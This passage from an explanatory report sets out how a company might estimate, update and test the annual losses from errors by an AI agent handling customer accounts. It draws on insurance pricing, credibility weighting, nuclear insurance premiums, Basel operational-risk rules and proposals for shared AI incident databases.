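| Chance of at least one loss above $100,000 | 19% |
| Chance of at least one loss above $1 million | 2% |
| Chance of a loss that reaches the $5 million cap | 0.12% |

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the estimate without the shock. The range for the controls covers roughly the miss rates that are consistent with 10 misses in a test of 500. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error, so the real rate could easily be that low.

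| Input | Range | Mean annual loss | Years between losses above $1 million | Years between losses of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | $104,000 | 100 | 810 |
| Error rate | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 to $104,000 | 1,000 to 100 | 8,100 to 810 |
| Errors caught | 99% to 96% | $52,000 to $208,000 | 200 to 50 | 1,600 to 400 |
| Tail index | 1.6 to 1.0 | $88,000 to $136,000 | 200 to 50 | 2,600 to 250 |
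| Cap | $5 million to $20 million | $104,000 to $111,000 | 100 | 810 |
| Common shock | None to 1% a year | $104,000 to $124,000 | 100 to 50 | 810 |

The error rate matters most for the mean and for losses around $1 million. At $5 million, the tail index matters about as much. Without the cap, the tail index would matter more than the error rate at $10 million, where it would change the frequency by a factor of 16.

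More testing can narrow the estimate of the error rate, but no affordable test will do the same for the tail index. The company can reduce the index's effect on the expected loss by lowering the cap. If staff had to approve further changes once the agent had touched 2,500 accounts, the company could lose at most $500,000 before someone checked. The mean annual loss, excluding the shock, would then be between $79,000 and $90,000 for any index from 1.0 to 1.6.

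### Combining several sources

Four losses a year is an upper bound, and a company that budgets for it will probably set aside too much. To get a best estimate, the company can use Bayesian updating, which starts from what similar cases suggest and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Suppose pooled records from similar deployers suggest one harmful error per 2,000 tasks, and the analyst gives them the same weight as 2,000 tasks with one error. Adding the 3,000 clean tests gives

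(1 + 0) / (2,000 + 3,000) = 1 error in 5,000 tasks.

After controls, that is 0.8 losses a year instead of 4. The 95% upper bound is 1 error in about 1,700 tasks, or 2.4 losses a year. The calculation uses a gamma distribution for the error rate, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The weight on the pooled records is a judgement, so the analyst should show the result with other weights.

Now suppose the agent causes two losses in its first year. The earlier estimate of 0.8 a year carries the weight of one loss in 1.25 years, so the new estimate is

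(1 + 2) / (1.25 + 1) = 1.33 losses a year.

Actuaries often reach the same result through credibility weighting. They multiply the company's own loss rate by a weight Z and the average rate of similar companies by 1 − Z, where

Z = t / (t + k).

Here t is the number of years of the company's own data, and k is the random variation from year to year divided by the true variation between companies. If similar companies average 0.8 losses a year and k is 1.25, one year of data gets a weight of 44%:

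44% × 2 + 56% × 0.8 = 1.33.

If the company keeps having two losses a year, its own record gets a weight of 80% after five years, and the estimate rises to 1.76 losses a year. The Bühlmann–Straub version of this method, which Gomes mentions for software subscriptions, also accounts for differences in exposure, so the record of a company with a million tasks gets more weight than that of a company with ten thousand.

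The company should give its own record much less weight when estimating the tail. If the estimated tail index were 1.3, it would need about 73 large losses to rule out an infinite mean, and at 0.2 large losses a year, that would take 365 years. It should use its own data for frequency and pooled data for large losses.

### When the model changes

Suppose the provider replaces the model after the first year, the company repeats its 3,000 tests without an error, and the new version then runs for six months without a loss. The company has to decide how much the two losses from the old version should count:

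| Weight on the old version's year | Calculation | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full | (1 + 2) / (1.25 + 1 + 0.5) | 1.09 |
| Half | (1 + 1) / (1.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) | 0.89 |
| None | 1 / (1.25 + 0.5) | 0.57 |

Dropping the old version's year of losses gives the lowest estimate, so a company that wants a lower premium has a reason to claim that every update makes past losses irrelevant. It is better to weight the old losses by running both versions on the same tasks. If both fail on mostly the same tasks, the old losses should count almost fully. The company should also set its rule for discounting old losses before it sees the new results.

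Old records can also make failures look more frequent than they now are. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* found that the rate of nuclear incidents had fallen since the 1970s, possibly because of reforms after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An analyst who gave every year equal weight would have overstated the later rate.

Cost data usually stay useful longer than error-rate data. Refunding a customer whose credit has vanished costs the same whichever model made the mistake.

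### Asking experts

No records exist for some inputs, such as the chance that a faulty model update gets past the controls. Structured expert judgement can provide estimates for these inputs without defaulting to the most confident expert's view. Each expert privately gives a range and the reasons for it. The organiser also asks questions with known answers, for example about past software outages, and gives more weight to experts whose ranges for those answers are accurate.

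Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for 20 such questions. The true answer falls inside the first expert's range 18 times and the second's only 11 times, so the second is clearly overconfident. If the organiser weights their estimates at 80% and 20%, and they put the annual chance of a shock at 1% and 0.1% respectively, the weighted average is 0.82%. An expert who was right about past outages may still misjudge agents, so the company should publish both experts' estimates as well as the average.

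Experts also can't estimate a failure they haven't thought of. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares how insurers have priced several kinds of catastrophe. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but cyber insurers had not considered that a pandemic would send people home to work on insecure computers, and had heavy losses.

### What nuclear insurers got right

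The nuclear insurers' figure of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years comes from their prices. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the American nuclear regulator, worked backwards from premiums to the accident rates they implied. One group of insurers charged at least $1 million a year for $300 million of property cover on a reactor. Expenses took about 30% of that, and accidents that used up the whole limit accounted for about 75% of losses. The premium therefore implied an annual chance of

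$1 million × 0.7 × 0.75 / $300 million = 1 in 571.

The highest premium, $1.75 million, implied a 1 in 327 chance of an accident. After adjusting for interest and refunds, and including liability cover, Chernick and colleagues estimated the chance at about 1 in 400, with a range from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200. American commercial reactors of the usual type had had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in 517 reactor-years. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000.

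The 1-in-400 figure comes from premiums for 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers already knew about the accident. Trout, however, presents the figure as a sign that they were accurate in advance.

*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) provides a fairer test, based on premiums quoted at a 1973 licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant itself. The premiums imply a chance of about 1 in 1,060 of an accident that does as much damage to outsiders as the 1979 accident did. The record at the time was about 1 in 500, so the insurers were too optimistic by a factor of about two. The official Reactor Safety Study implied a chance of 1 in 33,000, which was too optimistic by a factor of 66.

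One accident is weak evidence, though. A 95% interval based on one accident in 517 reactor-years runs from about 1 in 93 to 1 in 20,000, so the official figure for meltdowns is at the edge of that interval. The figures also cover different events, because insurers pay for some accidents that don't melt the core.

The premiums may not reflect what insurers believed, either. The 1973 prices imply a 1 in 1,700 chance of the largest accidents insurers covered, but that figure comes directly from a minimum price. Wood reports that the manager of the insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The insurers may therefore have thought such accidents were much rarer.

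The official study's estimate was probably too low because its researchers added up the probabilities of the fault sequences they had traced, so any sequence they missed made the total too small. Multiplying an agent's error rate by the share of errors that slip past the controls can also give too low an estimate, because it leaves out anything that makes the agent and the controls fail together. An insurer's quote is an easy way to check the result. If the quote is ten times the company's own estimate, the company should ask what the insurer is worried about before deciding that the price is unfair.

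### Why bank regulators gave up on internal models

Banks have built loss distributions like this one for operational risk, which includes fraud, system failures and staff mistakes. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. A bank could divide its losses into 56 groups, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven event types. It modelled the frequency and severity of losses in each group and added up the results. It then had to hold enough capital to cover a year of losses so bad that it should occur once in 1,000 years.

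The Basel Committee, which sets international rules for bank capital, replaced these models with a standard formula in a reform that BIS (2017) announced. Its main complaint was that banks' results weren't comparable. Peters and colleagues, who opposed the change, accept that banks' methods differed so much that their capital figures were difficult to compare. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) adds that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios during the financial crisis, and makes reducing "excessive variability" a key objective of the wider reform.

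The agent example has the same weakness. Without the cap or the shock, the loss expected once in 1,000 years is $2.7 million with a tail index of 1.6, $5.9 million with 1.3 and $20 million with 1.0. Two honest analysts could choose different indices and disagree by a factor of seven, and no company will have enough data to show which index is right. If a lower loss figure also saves the company money, it will probably prefer a higher index.

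Defenders of the models argued that the proposed formula was worse. The formula combined the size of a bank's business with its average losses over ten years, and it gave losses above €100 million almost three times the weight of those below €10 million. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose risk never changed. Under the formula, the required capital could more than double from one year to the next because a large loss had occurred. Two banks with identical risks could also get results that differed by more than a factor of two.

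Risk modellers at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse complained in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that the formula didn't link a bank's capital requirement to what its managers do. Practitioners quoted in Risk.net's *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* called the proposal a "tantrum-like reaction". Many of these critics built such models professionally, but that doesn't change the simulation results. Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the models and standardise how banks built them.

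The final rules let national regulators decide how to use past losses, according to ORX, an association that pools banks' loss data. Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks planned to reuse the models for the extra capital that supervisors set for each bank.

That seems about right for agents too. A regulator or insurer that compares companies shouldn't rely on each company's own estimate of a 1-in-1,000-year loss. But a formula based on revenue would give the example company the same result whether its agent had access to $5 million or $500,000, so the company still needs its own model to decide how much access to give it.

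### What an estimate should publish

Readers can judge an estimate only if they can rebuild it. For the example company, that requires at least the following:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as a harmful error and as a loss, whether customers' losses count, and whether the figures are before or after recoveries and insurance |
| Exposure | 200,000 tasks a year, with the model version, the agent's permissions and the human checks in place |
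| Frequency | 3,000 tests with no errors and 500 planted errors with 10 missed, as well as the rates calculated from them |
| Ranges | A low, a best and a high estimate for each input, and the results with each |
| Tail | The $100,000 threshold, the tail index and its source, the number of large losses behind it, and the cap |
| Correlation | The chance and size of a common shock, the model provider, and whether the controls use the same model |
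| Weights | How much each source counts, and the rule for discounting old data |

A company may not want to reveal its permissions and controls to attackers, but it can still show them to an insurer or auditor.

### Testing the estimate against later losses

The company should record its forecast before the year starts, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. Suppose it expects 0.8 losses and has three. The chance of three or more losses is 4.7% if the true rate is exactly 0.8, but 8.8% after allowing for the company's uncertainty about the rate. Three losses are therefore a warning that the estimate was too low, but not yet proof. A year without losses would hardly test the forecast, since it had a 56% chance.

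The company can check the error rate much faster by counting the errors its controls catch. The controls should catch about three errors a month if the agent makes one in 5,000 tasks, and about 16 if it makes one in 1,000. The company could tell these rates apart within a month or two, long before it had enough losses to compare. It should also keep planting errors, because staff who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

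The tail is much harder to test. In 1,000 company-years like the example, with four losses a year and no shock, the expected number of losses above $1 million is about 10 if the tail index is 1.3 and about 20 if it is 1.0. An analyst can tell the two apart with that much data, but getting it requires 1,000 companies to pool a year of records. If they all use the same provider, a single faulty update could cause more such losses than expected under either index, so the analyst has to separate losses with a shared cause before comparing the counts.

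Insurers can also check their estimates against the loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. Trout gives 40% to 60% as a typical target. American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya, which suggests that they had priced in a large attack. But Trout notes that a good overall ratio is weak evidence that each customer paid the right price. An insurer should also compare claims with forecasts separately for customers it rated as safe and as risky.

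### Shared incident records

Pooled records of losses from agent failures would help with almost every step of the estimate. Banks already pool records of their operational losses. ORX's *Basel III and standardised approaches to capital* used a global database of these losses to examine how the new capital formula would affect banks.

Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents. Each record would describe what happened, the system and its underlying model, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the organisations involved and the root cause, and could include redacted traces. The proposed fields don't include exposure, such as the number of tasks the agent ran. Without exposure figures, including those of companies that had no incidents, the database could improve estimates of severity but not of frequency.

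Many incidents would never reach the database because nobody would notice them, so Trout and colleagues want deployers to install software that detects unusual behaviour. Companies also have to agree on what to report, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance. A broad definition would collect thousands of trivial errors, while a narrow one would exclude near misses that reveal a weakness before it causes a loss. Agents are also used in so many industries that a reporting form detailed enough for a bank may be a burden for a small shop.

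Insurers have often kept claims data to themselves to gain an edge in pricing. Trout and colleagues blame this on competition rather than antitrust rules, since United States law already lets insurers pool claims data. They argue that hoarding makes little sense for AI because the data go out of date quickly. That's plausible, but an insurer with the best data on this year's agents could still win a lot of business this year.

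Deployers and developers worry about their reputations and lawsuits. Removing names helps, but a detailed account of an unusual failure can still identify the company. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information, which is one reason they think voluntary reporting won't be enough.

Governments have made limited progress in sharing information about AI failures and threats. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that information will go only to the authorities. The American government's AI plan recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. By July 2026 work on the centre appeared to have stalled, and Congress had repeatedly let the law that supports such centres lapse. Even if the centre opens, it would do little for a company whose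 agent gives away customers' credit, because few such companies run critical infrastructure.
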